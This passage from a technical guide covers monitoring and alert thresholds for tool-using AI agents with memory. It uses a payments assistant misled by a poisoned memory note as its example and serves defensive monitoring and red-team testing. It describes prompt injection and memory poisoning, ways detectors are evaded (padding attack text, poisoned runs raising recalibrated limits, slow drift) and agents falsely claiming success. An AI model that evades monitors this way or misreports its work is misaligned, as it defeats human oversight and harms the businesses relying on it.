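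The thresholds are also surprisingly low. On one benchmark, *DriftGuard* rewrote any memory with an estimated risk of 3.3% or more. *DriftGuard* set its thresholds separately for each benchmark, and a company would have to set its own using replays of its agent. The paper also cautions that rewriting may not stay safe against new attacks or in other fields.

A high score is a prediction about the entry and doesn't establish that the entry changed this action. For the payments assistant, a high score could justify holding a payment for a few minutes while replays against simulated tools test whether the suspected note changed the action.

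## Scoring whole runs for unusual behaviour

A run can follow every written rule and still look wrong as a whole. For example, the payments assistant might look up 40 suppliers before paying one small invoice, with each lookup permitted and the bank details matching the company's records. Run-level detectors are meant to catch such cases by combining the steps so far into a single score and raising an alert when it crosses a limit. Some detectors score the run after every step, early enough to stop it, and others wait until it has finished.

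Most detectors that score whole runs are trained on harmless runs, so the score measures how unusual a run is. Using that score as a security alert assumes that unusual runs tend to be harmful.

### TraceAegis: learned rules about order and data

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns its rules from past runs. It needs only gateway logs of each tool's inputs and outputs and the order in which the tools were called, not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

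In one TraceAegis example, an agent at a clinic reads a patient's symptoms, asks which departments fit, and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels by the order in which harmless runs call them, then splits each run into short chains, such as symptom, department, orthopaedic checklist. A language model merges similar chains into a rule, such as that knee or arm pain can lead to orthopaedics. A new run raises an alert if it contains an unknown chain or a known chain with the wrong content, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department.

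The researchers tested this on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they created 150 runs with an unfamiliar tool order and 150 with a familiar order but wrong content. On the purchase-request runs, TraceAegis with the model DeepSeek-V3 caught all 150 with an unfamiliar order and 130 with wrong content. DeepSeek-V3 without the learned rules caught 143 and 84. The published precision implies about 21 false alarms in 300 harmless runs, or 7%. At that rate, the payments assistant's runs would trigger 700 false alarms a day.

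In a further test on an agent in real use at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal team had crafted. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

TraceAegis would probably pass the payment of 24 March because its tool order is familiar and the content check is lenient. The check counts a condition as met if at least one item in it resembles the rule, and it ignores missing or extra items. A genuine invoice from a known supplier could satisfy that despite the wrong account. TraceAegis also never drops a relation it has learned between tools, so a team that removes a poisoned run from the training history has to rebuild the rules.

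### Trajectory Guard: a small sequence model

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network to do two things. It compares the task with the list of steps, to find plans that don't suit the task. It also compresses the steps into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the list from them, which works badly when the order makes little sense. Training minimises

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

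where L_match is large if another task's steps fit the task as well as its own do, and L_rebuild is the error in the rebuilt list.

For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into each of 836 runs. The network caught 91% of these runs with a precision of 94%, which implies it flagged roughly 5% of the harmless runs. It also caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither of the latter sets contained harmless runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

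Some of the inserted steps are merely odd. One closes a music app in the middle of a task about new releases, and another searches for new applications while handling a phone company's customer request. Catching these shows that the network can detect out-of-place steps, but not that it can detect dangerous ones.

### TrajAD: a verifier that names the faulty step

An alert is easier to investigate if it identifies a specific step. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model to read the task, the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, then give a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. They made the training examples by changing one step of a good run and having another model continue from the error. The errors include wrong tools, needless loops and carrying on after the task is finished, but no attacks.

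TrajAD's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, averaged 82% across normal and faulty runs, compared with 70% for the same model before fine-tuning. Finding the error required the right step number and a description that at least loosely matched the true error. TrajAD scored 54% on this and the original model scored 6%. The description matters because models could reach about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

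When the researchers left one field of tasks out of the training, detection in that field was still 83%, but the score for locating the error was 38%, compared with 53% when the field was included. Memory adds another limit, because the cause of an error can lie in an earlier run. In the 24 March run, the first wrong step is the payment, but the note that led to it came from another run three weeks earlier.

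### A language model as judge

A general language model can judge runs without special training, but how well it does depends heavily on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and inserted single errors into correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs to judge alongside 100 correct ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the error left the reply to the customer unchanged, for instance when the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility. A judge that saw only the request and the reply did not detect these errors. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the error, but flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

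When the same model could see every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model with those instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The first model also did worse on errors that nobody had inserted. When a language model ran the desk, a rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs. The step-checking judge flagged six of those 13 and four of the other 47.

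Judges are also poor at checking what an agent claims. Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed 41 of 50 invented promises in the replies. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that small text classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge, with the same amount of human review.

To detect hijacked agents, a judge model can check whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck, a published judge prompt, does this using the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tools' outputs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested it on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of harmless ones. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 90%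 and 17%. AlignmentCheck would have little reason to flag the run on 24 March, because the clerk wanted to pay the supplier and the assistant appears to be doing so.

### Numerical measurements at every step

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, avoids calling a second language model at every step. Software turns each step into at least 43 numbers that describe its text, the tool used, any error and how uncertain the model was about its words. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers. A large prediction error means a surprising step, and the detector adds these surprises up:

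Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

z is the surprise at step t compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance that the detector subtracts at each step. Suppose κ is 0.5, the limit is 2, and four steps have surprises of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The sum S rises to 0.5, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.2, so the fourth step raises an alert even though no single step was very surprising. S starts at zero in every run, so nothing carries over from 3 March to 24 March.

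The five designs differ in what they need before a team can use them:

| Design | Reads | Learns from | Test anomalies | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Tool inputs, outputs and order | Harmless runs of the same agent | Manufactured | None reported |
| Trajectory Guard | Task and list of steps | 5,752 harmless runs | Mostly manufactured, plus 184 failure logs | 32 ms per run on a graphics processor, 161 ms without |
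| TrajAD | Task, reasoning, actions and results | About 57,000 runs, half with inserted errors | Manufactured | None reported |
| Mohammadi's step-checking judge | Request, every step and reply | No extra training | Manufactured, plus 13 faulty runs by a live agent | About 10 s per run |
| Dubey's step measurements | Numbers describing each step | Healthy runs of the same agent and settings | Mostly inserted into runs, some natural | Under 1 ms per step |

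A ten-second delay is usually acceptable for a payment. Volume is a bigger obstacle, since one workstation working at that speed would need about 29 hours to judge each day's 10,000 runs.

### What happened on real runs

Dubey's data consist of 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, from three local models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper says in one place that 770 of these runs used real tools with live agents and in another that all 2,823 did, so the larger number may overstate the count of live runs.

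To save money, the cheap detector can pass only suspicious steps to a judge. Dubey simulated this with an assumed judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of healthy cases. The combination recovered 82% of the detections that judging every step would give. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. With those rates in the simulation, the recovered share fell to 43%. That figure is a simulated share, not a detection rate on live runs, and the drop shows how much the first result depended on optimistic assumptions about the judge.

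On the recorded runs, a detector trained on one model's healthy runs wrongly flagged 75% of another model's healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a healthy one, was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.89 when the detector was trained on the second model's own runs. At a temperature of 0.9, the detector wrongly flagged 36% of healthy runs even when Dubey calibrated it at that temperature.

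Failures are also hard to detect in short runs. On another project's data, the detector caught only 4.8% of failures at a limit meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the error. The payments assistant makes about three tool calls per run, so the sum would have little time to grow.

Exact checks did better than the detector where someone could say what a correct result looks like. One check recalculated the agent's stated totals from the tool results. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the detector caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Adding a second check, for missing tool calls, raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in those runs, but on 120 later runs the two checks together still caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

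Dubey also tried to repair failed runs by returning the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45% of wrong runs, compared with 16% for a plain retry. This would help less with a poisoned note, because the agent would read the same note again. Dubey saw the same problem with broken tools, which returned the same bad result on a retry. A repair after a memory alert should therefore leave out the suspected entry, and it has to happen before the payment goes out.

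### Unusual runs and harmful runs

A detector that looks for unusual runs can flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones. Suppose it scores each run as 1 minus its tool-sequence similarity to the closest harmless run, and raises an alert when the score exceeds 0.5. The first time a clerk asks the payments assistant to recover a duplicate payment, the assistant finds the invoice, finds the payment, requests a refund and emails the supplier. Only the first call matches the usual sequence of three (find the invoice, look up the account, pay). Three edits on a list of four calls give a similarity of 0.25 and a score of 0.75, so the legitimate request raises an alert. The harmful payment of 24 March has a similarity of 1, so it scores 0 and raises no alert.

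Abbasi and colleagues measured false alarms in detectors they had trained. One flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. Another, a sequence model, flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when all the tools were familiar, and 74% when the researchers hid every tool's name to imitate an agent with new tools. Hiding some names during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, so a team can reduce this problem before it gives an agent new tools.

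A detector can also learn patterns peculiar to its training data instead of the signs of an attack. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark ranked AgentDojo's runs no better than chance. When the researchers added 1,200 harmless characters to the text that carried each attack, the sequence model's detection rate fell from 68% to zero, though they didn't check whether the longer attacks would still work. Six of the 11 published evaluations they reviewed, including those of TraceAegis and TrajAD, had no test on a second benchmark or data source.

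Looking for dangerous types of action instead doesn't solve the problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that such rules flagged 97% of successful attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks but also 79% of harmless runs, because customers ask banks to move money.

A judge can at least consider harm directly. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prompts its judge to check whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope and whether it did anything unsafe, not whether the run was rare. But the March note states that the company approved the new account, and a judge without the supplier records may accept that, just as the assistant did. In Dubey's test, the judge caught every case where the agent abandoned its goal, but only 18% of those where the agent had received corrupted content.

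### Which memory problems a score could catch

No study of these five designs tested an agent with memory that lasts between runs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls anomalies in memory usage a less-explored area. *MEMSAD* (2026) tests a detector on memory poisoning, but the detector scores single entries rather than whole runs. Leong lists TraceAegis among the detectors that miss framework reads.

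The estimates below are therefore inferences from how the detectors work:

| Problem | Could a run score catch it? |
|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Often, if it adds a step that the task doesn't need, such as an extra email |
| Planted false fact | Rarely, because one value changes and the steps stay the same |
| Bad example | Sometimes, if the detector compares the names in the request with those in the tool calls |
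| Dormant trigger | Only in the run where the entry takes effect, and only if the steps change |
| Slow drift | Poorly, because each run looks much like the one before |
| Stale note | Rarely, for the same reason as a false fact |
| Wrong summary | Sometimes, if the agent leaves out an approval step that harmless runs include |

Detecting slow drift requires a score that carries over from one run to the next. Dubey found that every detector that looked for surprising steps missed gradual changes of goal, even within a single run. A team could apply the running sum to daily figures, such as the share of bank-detail changes that the assistant accepted without confirmation. If that share stayed slightly above its fixed baseline for weeks, the sum would keep rising.

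*MemoryDojo* could help test such ideas. It has 680 task sessions across 31 sequences, and the poison enters through one tool result in a known session. A team could score every later session with and without the poison and see whether the scores differ in the sessions where the agent does harm.

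## Setting the alert threshold

A detector that scores runs needs a threshold above which it raises an alert. Harm is rarer in live traffic than in most test sets, so a team should start with the number of alerts people can review each day and work back to a threshold.

### Working back from the alerts people can examine

Suppose one of the payments assistant's 10,000 daily runs is harmful, and a detector has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. On an average day, it raises about 100 false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so about one alert in 126 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 0.8 false alarms a day, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.8/9,999, or about 0.008%.

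Showing that a detector meets such a low rate takes a lot of data. The reasoning is the same as for the 15 harmless cases in OWASP's benchmark. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below α, the detector must stay silent on n independent harmless runs, where

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real | Harmless runs needed, with no alarm |
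|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 3.8% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.008% | 0.8 | 50% | About 37,500 |

The assistant completes 37,500 runs in less than four days, but the team has to know that all of them were harmless. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the team should expect nearly four harmful runs among them. The table's fixed detection rate of 80% is also optimistic, because a stricter limit usually catches fewer harmful runs.

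If two analysts can each spend two hours a day on alerts, and each alert takes 12 minutes, together they can examine 20 a day. That allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, and roughly one alert in 26 will be real.

This may be good enough, because the right precision depends on what a missed run costs. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, examining an alert saves an average of 33 euros if each theft would take 4,180 euros, as the March payment did, and a short review could cost less than that. Attention is the harder problem, since an analyst who has just dismissed 125 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. An automatic second check, such as the replay test, could remove many of the false alarms before a person sees them.

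### One limit for the whole run

Many detectors produce a score after every step. If a team chooses a limit that 1% of harmless steps exceed, far more than 1% of harmless runs will raise an alert. With n independent steps and a false-alarm rate of p at each, the rate per run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a 40-step run has a 33% chance of raising at least one. The payments assistant makes only about three tool calls per run, but its false alarm rate per run would still be 3%, or 300 false alarms a day instead of 100.

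Steps in the same run are rarely independent. For example, an unusual supplier name might raise the score at every step. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that without independence, the alert rate per run can lie anywhere between the per-step rate p and n × p, where n is the number of steps. For 40 steps at 1%, that range is 1% to 40%, so the per-step rate doesn't determine how many runs will trigger an alert. The team could divide its 1% by 40 to keep the per-run rate at or below 1%, but this would be stricter than necessary if high scores tend to occur together.

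A better solution is to set the limit using only the highest score in each run. A run raises at least one alert exactly when its highest score exceeds the limit, so this method controls the share of runs that raise an alert, regardless of how many steps they have or how closely those steps are related.

If software retries failed payments, one request can produce several runs, and analysts must handle an alert on any of them. The team may then want one limit per request, but this can reduce the share of harmful cases a monitor catches. In Gao's tests, a monitor that read the agent's text caught 36% of harmful cases at a 5% limit when each case was a single attempt, and 5% when each case covered ten attempts. Part of the difference may come from the cases themselves, since the first comparison had 14 harmful ones and the second had 38.

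### Conformal calibration

To set a limit on a run's highest score, the team takes n harmless calibration runs that it didn't use to train the detector and ranks them by their highest scores. If a new harmless run resembles these, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 19 calibration runs there are 20 places, so the new run has a 10% chance of landing in the top two. Raising an alert only when a run's highest score exceeds the 18th-lowest calibration score therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

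For any number of runs n and any target rate α, the team uses the score at place k, counting from the lowest:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alert only when a score is strictly above the limit. The chance that a new harmless run triggers an alert is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than α. Statisticians call this method conformal calibration. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies it to robots and reports that the actual false-alert rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below α. The scores don't have to be probabilities, because only their order matters.

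The formula works only if k is no larger than n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

Setting an alert threshold requires at least 99 runs for a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 499 for 0.2% and 12,499 for 0.008%. With fewer runs, no threshold meets the target, so the detector can't raise any alerts.

The last figure is much lower than the 37,500 in the table because it comes with a weaker guarantee. The formula controls only the average rate over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, so a team with an unlucky set could get a limit that is too low. To be 95% confident in its own limit, the team needs the larger number.

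Both guarantees assume that future harmless runs resemble the calibration runs, with the same mix of tasks, the same model build and comparable memory. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another study of robots, calibrates on familiar tasks and notes that the guarantee is only approximate on new ones. The 95% version also requires independent runs, so 30 repeats of one request don't count as 30 independent runs.

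Better calibration can save some work by reducing false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested conformal calibration on phishing detection, with 2% of emails malicious. False alarms fell from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% interval 10 to 43).

### E-valuator's sequential test

Conformal calibration can set a limit for any score, including a poor one. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, also try to improve the score by combining evidence across steps. Their method starts with a verifier, usually another language model, that rates the run after each step. It then calculates how much more likely the ratings so far are in a failed run than in a successful one:

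Mₜ = p_fail(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p_success(S₁, …, Sₜ)

S is the verifier's rating at each step, and M starts at 1. In a successful run, M can rise or fall, but its expected value never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. An alert threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how long the run lasts.

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so E-valuator estimates M from labelled runs. At each step, a simple classifier estimates the chance g that the run will succeed. If q is the share of all runs that succeed, then

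Mₜ ≈ (1 − g)/g × q/(1 − q)

Suppose 80% of runs succeed. If the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, M is 4 × 4 = 16, which is below the limit of 20. If the next step lowers that chance to 10%, M rises to 9 × 4 = 36, which triggers an alert.

Because the estimates contain errors, a limit of 1/α no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α. E-valuator instead ranks each run's highest value of M in a separate set of successful runs and picks the limit from those values. The false-alarm rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those runs. Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5% to keep the overall rate at 5%. Splitting an overall rate of 0.2% in the same proportion would require about 4,700 harmless runs.

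E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. On one set, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%, it flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. A calibrated limit on the verifier's raw ratings caught only 36% of failed runs, so combining the evidence helped. An uncalibrated version of Ville's limit caught 84%, but its false-alarm rate was 41%, slightly above the target.

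A 40% false-alarm rate would mean 4,000 false alerts a day for the payments assistant. Sadhuka and colleagues leave the detection of harmful runs to future work. The method also needs examples of failure. A team with one harmful run a day would have to simulate most of these examples, and M would then measure how closely a run resembles the simulated attacks. As with Dubey's detector, little evidence can build up because the assistant's runs are short.

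### Good ranking without usable alarms

A high AUROC means that a detector usually ranks harmful runs above harmless ones, but it doesn't guarantee useful alerts. Suppose that of 100 harmless runs, six score above every harmful run and the other 94 score below every harmful run. The AUROC is 0.94. If at most 5% of harmless runs may trigger alerts, the threshold must exclude at least one of those six. Every harmful run scores lower still, so none of them triggers an alert.

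Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, found another way this can happen. Their main monitor estimates the risk that a run will fail within the next few steps. They also trained 48 simpler monitors, called finite automata, one for each combination of four sets of agent tasks, four sizes and three random starts. An automaton moves between a limited number of states, each with a fixed risk score. With conformal limits set for 10% false alarms, 25 of the 48 raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 that monitored web browsing.

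The scores were too coarse. The browsing data contained 136 successful calibration runs, so at most 12 could score above the limit. In a related group of automata that raised no alerts for the same reason, between 15 and 62 of those runs passed through the state with the highest risk score. A limit below that score would have flagged too many successful runs, and any other limit would have flagged nothing because no state scored higher.

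The silent browsing automata ranked steps fairly well, with an average precision of 0.78 to 0.80. A 16-state automaton for customer-service tasks had an average precision of only 0.54, yet it caught 84% of failed runs with 9% false alarms. These precision figures aren't strictly comparable, because steps close to a failure were more common in the browsing data. A cleaner test kept the tasks the same and allowed the automata many more states. The number of silent automata fell from 13 to one, while average precision changed by less than 0.03.

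The main monitor did raise alerts, because almost every run had a different highest score, but many of its alerts on browsing runs came late. The version that looked three steps ahead caught 51% of failed browsing runs. On average, only 3.5% of a failed run was left after the first alert, counting missed failures as zero. On the customer-service tasks, it caught 99.7% of failed runs with an average of 16.5% of the run left, although its average precision was lower (0.70, compared with 0.84 for browsing).

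The monitor's false-alarm rate on customer-service tasks averaged between 11% and 13%, depending on how far ahead it predicted, which is above the 10% target. All of these monitors used the same split of runs into calibration and test sets, and chance could explain a gap of this size.

Language-model judges can have the same problem with coarse scores. If a judge rates runs from 0 to 10 and gives 1% of harmless runs a 10, any limit that produces alerts will flag at least 1% of harmless runs, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2% is impossible. *ConformalGuard* found that calibration made no practical difference at low limits when a model's scores were coarse, and that averaging repeated answers from GPT-4o gave finer scores and better results. Before relying on a judge, a team should count how many different highest scores its calibration runs have and how many runs share the top one.

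### Alarm policies for activation monitors

An activation monitor reads the numbers inside a language model as the model processes text. A company that rents its model usually can't access these numbers, but Gao's October 2026 study of activation monitors has lessons for any detector. Gao treats the score, the rule for combining scores and the alert threshold as a single alarm policy, and tests that policy on data not used to set it.

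One experiment tested an agent running on a small Qwen model on prompt-injection tasks from AgentDojo. A monitor that averaged the model's activations ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Each case consisted of ten attempts at one task. But with the alert threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per case, the monitor caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

Two other monitors had thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had been alike, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time. The model and thresholds hadn't changed, so the new tasks probably differed enough from the calibration tasks to break the 10% guarantee.

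An overall rate can also hide where the false alarms occur. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. All the harmful cases it caught also involved Slack, so it gave no protection on the other tasks.

In a further test on web tasks, there were only 23 independent groups of harmless runs for calibration. Limiting false alarms to 10% with 95% confidence requires 29 groups, and limiting them to 5% requires 59. Without enough groups to set a valid limit, the monitors raised no alerts, and Gao refuses to report this as a false-alarm rate of zero. A dashboard should likewise distinguish between a detector that found nothing and one that had no valid limit.

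Activation monitors may still be useful despite these results. On a task of recognising high-stakes requests, combining activations with text raised the detection rate at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. The AgentDojo test also had two fewer harmful cases than its planned minimum and covered only one small model and one type of attack.

### A cumulative sum for slow drift

Limits on single runs can miss slow drift. A cumulative-sum chart can catch it by applying the running sum from Dubey's detector to a daily figure:

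S_d = max(0, S_{d−1} + x_d − μ − κ)

Here x is the figure for day d, μ is its average over a fixed baseline, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alert when S exceeds a limit h. A common choice for κ is half the smallest increase worth detecting.

Suppose the payments assistant normally accepts 2% of bank-detail changes without confirmation, with a standard deviation of one percentage point from day to day. The team wants to detect a rise to 3%, so it sets κ to 0.5 points and h to 4 points. Each day adds the amount by which the share exceeds 2.5%, or subtracts the shortfall:

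| Day | Share without confirmation | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0% | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.5% | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.5% | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.0% | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.5% | +1.0 | 4.5 |

The chart raises an alert on day 8. A simple daily limit at three standard deviations would not have raised one, because that limit would be 5% and no day came close to it.

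If the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, this chart takes about eight days on average to detect a lasting rise to 3%, while the simple limit takes about 44. The chart also raises more false alarms, about one every 11 months compared with one every two years for the simple limit. When there are only a few unconfirmed changes a day, the daily figures are skewed and false alarms are more frequent, so the team should test different values of h on data from its own harmless days.

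An average over all suppliers can still hide a shift that affects only one. A planted note might stop the assistant from confirming changes for a single supplier, and the average would hardly move. Separate charts for new suppliers or large accounts would make such a shift easier to see, but every chart adds false alarms.

### How memory breaks the assumption

Conformal calibration assumes that the order of harmless runs doesn't matter, so a run from next month could just as well have been in the calibration set. Memory makes the order matter, because each write changes what later runs can retrieve. By the time the team monitors the agent, its memory is different from what it was during calibration.

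Even harmless notes can have this effect. Suppose after a month the assistant knows its regular suppliers well enough to skip a lookup in 3% of runs, and the detector scores those runs above the limit. The analysts would get 300 extra alerts a day, though nothing is wrong. If the notes instead made all runs look more ordinary, harmful runs could fall below the limit. The only sign would be a drop in alerts, which a team might welcome.

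Shared notes also make runs less independent. If 200 calibration runs retrieved the same note and took the same unusual step because of it, they provide much less information than 200 unrelated runs would. A team can reduce this problem by using only one run per supplier or per memory entry when it sets the threshold.

If the assumption still holds, about half of new harmless runs should score above the median of the calibration runs. With 10,000 independent runs a day, chance moves that figure by only about half a percentage point, so 53% would be a clear warning. Shared notes make the figure vary more, but a lasting shift is still a good reason to recalibrate. This simple test reveals a change much sooner than watching the few runs near the limit.

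### Recalibrating on a schedule

The most direct response is to recalculate the limit every week or so from recent runs, so that it reflects the current memory and mix of tasks. A short period gives the best match but may contain too few runs, while a longer one includes runs from when the agent was slightly different. The assistant produces enough runs in a day to set a limit with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, but rare tasks may need months.

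Recalibration is dangerous when some recent runs are already poisoned. Suppose the team uses 9,999 runs and a target of 0.2%, which sets the limit at the 20th-highest score and leaves 19 runs above it. During the week, a planted instruction causes 30 runs to send data to an outside address, and all 30 get the same very high score. The old limit flagged them, but the analysts dismissed the alerts or hadn't reached them yet. If those runs go into the calibration set as harmless, the new limit rises to their score, and later runs that do the same thing raise no alert.

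The poisoned runs make up only 0.3% of the calibration set. Even fewer can distort a stricter limit. With 12,499 runs and a target of 0.008%, the limit equals the highest score, so one harmful run can determine it.

Only the highest-scoring runs affect the limit, so the problem is manageable. In the example, the team could check the top 50 by hand against the supplier records and the approval log. It should remove only the runs that turn out to be harmful, because removing harmless runs that look odd would lower the limit and produce more false alarms than planned.

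Waiting a few weeks before adding a run to the calibration set gives suppliers and customers time to report damage, but it makes the set older. The team can reduce the risk by keeping the old limit active alongside the new one for a while and reviewing any run that crosses only the old one. If the new limit is much higher, a person should find out why before accepting it.

### Separate limits by task and possible harm

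Recalibration controls the overall false-alarm rate but doesn't ensure that alerts go to the runs that matter most. A team can divide its daily alert capacity between groups of runs. If 3,000 of the assistant's runs make payments and 7,000 only look things up, the team might reserve 15 of its 20 alerts for payments and five for lookups. That limits alerts to 0.5% of payment runs and about 0.07% of lookup runs.

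Separate limits would have exposed the concentration of alarms that Gao found in Slack tasks. They also protect against a change in the mix of tasks, since a busy week for refunds no longer affects the limit for payments. However, each group needs its own calibration runs, about 600 for payments and about 4,200 for lookups at 95% confidence. If the assistant recovers duplicate payments only 20 times a month, the team has no sound basis for a low limit on that group and might review every case instead.

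The response can vary as well. *ConformalGuard* assigns events to one of four levels: automatic clearance, review by an analyst, escalation to a specialist and automatic blocking. For each level of intervention, it calibrates a limit on the share of harmless events that receive that level or a stricter one. The company could send 0.2% of the payments assistant's harmless runs to an analyst but automatically hold only 0.02%, or two payments a day. It might accept more holds than permanent refusals because a delayed payment is only a nuisance.

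### Combining weak signals

Changing the alert threshold can't help much when harmful and harmless runs get similar scores, so the team needs more evidence about each run. Suppose a note from an outside source reaches the model in 20% of harmless runs, and 0.5% of harmless runs pay into an account that is new for the supplier. If the two signals were independent, both would occur in 0.1% of harmless runs, or ten a day.

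The two signals are unlikely to be independent, because suppliers often announce new accounts by email and the assistant takes notes on those emails. If 80% of harmless payments to new accounts follow such a note, the two signals will occur together in harmless runs 40 times a day. With an 80% detection rate, one alert in 51 would then be real, compared with one in 14 if the signals were independent. To account for this overlap, the team should calculate one combined score for each run and calibrate it on harmless runs.

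If every signal raises its own alert, the false alerts add up. Three detectors that each flag 0.2% of harmless runs can together flag as many as 0.6%, or 60 runs a day, so they have to share one alert budget.

Adding a condition that checks a record the agent can't change helps most. If staff enter 39 of every 40 genuine account changes in the company's approval log, alerting only when the log has no approval for the change cuts false alarms from 40 a day to one. If the combined rule still catches 80% of harmful runs, 44% of its alerts are real. The payment of 24 March meets all three conditions.

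## Testing the detections and handling an alert

A rule that should catch the payment of 24 March may miss it if the memory service rewords the note or the log omits a field. To test the rule, a team has to deliberately make the assistant go wrong in a copy of its working environment where the payment tool moves no money.

### A test that starts with the email

*MemPoison* builds each test case from a harmless history, an injected text, a later request that should make the agent retrieve the memory, and the expected behaviour of both a clean agent and a poisoned one. The same format works for testing alerts if every harmful case has a matching harmless one.

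The harmful case can use the email of 3 March. The harmless case can use an email with the same wording, but the change of bank details is genuine and appears in the supplier records and the approval log. A rule that raises an alert on both does not distinguish fraud from a genuine change.

1. Fill a test store with realistic notes, including some about the same supplier.
2. Send the email through the assistant's normal mailbox, then check what the store contains.
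3. Run several ordinary sessions that read and write memory.
4. Copy the store and ask the assistant to pay the invoice. Repeat this ten times, starting from the same copy each time.
5. For each repeat, record whether the note reached the model, whether the assistant paid the wrong account, and when any alert came.
6. Do the same with the harmless email.

A tester who writes the note straight into the memory store skips any rewording that would happen when the agent saves it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. If the stored note omits the date, a temporary procedure becomes permanent, and a tester who wrote the note by hand would miss this error.

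The existing notes and the delay also affect the result. When *MemoryDojo* filled five memory systems with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, all five retrieved the poison less often. In one of them, Letta, the share of later sessions that retrieved it fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack no longer changed the agent's behaviour. A test on an empty store can therefore exaggerate the danger. But the attack still worked on the other four systems, so a full store does not protect an agent by itself.

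Repeats from one copy all use the same stored wording, so the team should also run the whole sequence more than once.

Many test attacks will fail. Chen and colleagues tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. A team can measure a payment alert's detection rate only on runs in which the assistant pays the wrong account. To get 20 such runs at that success rate, the team would need to prepare about 40 cases.

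### What 20 scenarios can show

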